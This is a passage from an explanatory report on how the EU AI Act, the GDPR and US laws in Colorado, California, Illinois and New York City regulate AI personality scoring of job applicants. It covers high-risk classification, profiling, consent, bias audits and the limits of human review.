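The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and puts strict duties on others that it classifies as high-risk. It does not ban personality scoring in hiring. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but not personality assessment. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or voice, so that ban does not cover a program that reads only typed answers. It could cover one that also infers a candidate's mood from a video.

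The European Commission's *Employment* page, however, describes a system that scores written or spoken answers in an online assessment and ranks applicants to decide whom to interview, which is almost exactly what Sapia sells. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk and sees no exception that would apply.

The exceptions are for systems that don't materially influence a decision, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task. They don't apply to listed systems that profile people. The text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, says such a system "shall always be considered to be high-risk", so a vendor can't avoid that classification by arguing that a recruiter always has the last word. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that profiling has the same meaning here as in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.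 It means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, which clearly includes estimating someone's Agreeableness from an answer.

The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the rule on profiling is in the Act itself, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the guidelines.

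Using trait scores after hiring can also be high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the employment category includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' traits. The Commission places some analysis of groups outside the category, such as a tool that follows general trends in what people post about an employer without analysing particular users.

As of December 2026, employers and vendors do not yet have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. An amendment published in July moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses including employment, as the National Law Review reports and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Once the duties apply,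 providers will have to declare how accurate their systems are. The Act sets no minimum correlation, so a provider could declare 0.28 for Agreeableness and still sell the score.

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers inferred traits as well as facts that people supply. A score attached to a named applicant is personal data even if it is wrong. As adopted, the GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing. Its preamble gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose trait scores determine who gets an interview.

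The GDPR gives special protection to data about health but not personality, so a program that infers depression from an applicant's answers would face stricter rules than one that scores Openness. Consent is also a weak basis for scoring applicants, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, which is doubtful when refusing could mean losing the chance of a job. Dai and colleagues relied on applicants' acceptance of Sapia's privacy policy for their research.

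### What American law allows

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the rules depend on the state or city. Colorado's are among the most specific. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), the state replaced its earlier AI law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November, a score that an employer looks at before or while deciding is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, points out that employers can rebut this presumption only with evidence of a real review, such as what else the recruiter considered and whether they had the authority to disagree. Early enforcement may be light, because the state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw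 (2026) quotes that promise in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which objected that the promise is not binding.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but only for businesses that the state's privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). In Illinois, HB 3773 has applied since January 2026 (AI Law Tracker). It extends the state's Human Rights Act to AI in employment and forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect.

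An earlier law, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it does not check whether a score named "Agreeableness" measures agreeableness, so a program that assigned random scores would probably pass.

Employers remain responsible for the outcome even when they buy the software from someone else, according to the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb, quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). He says that courts are also letting claims against vendors proceed, as in a case against the software company Workday.

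Both the AI Act and Colorado's rules rely heavily on human review. A reviewer can catch some mistakes, such as a high anger score caused by the words "mad rush". But a recruiter who rereads the café worker's answers has no more evidence than the program had. To correct a wrong score, the reviewer would usually need information that isn't in the answers, such as how the applicant treated colleagues in their last job.
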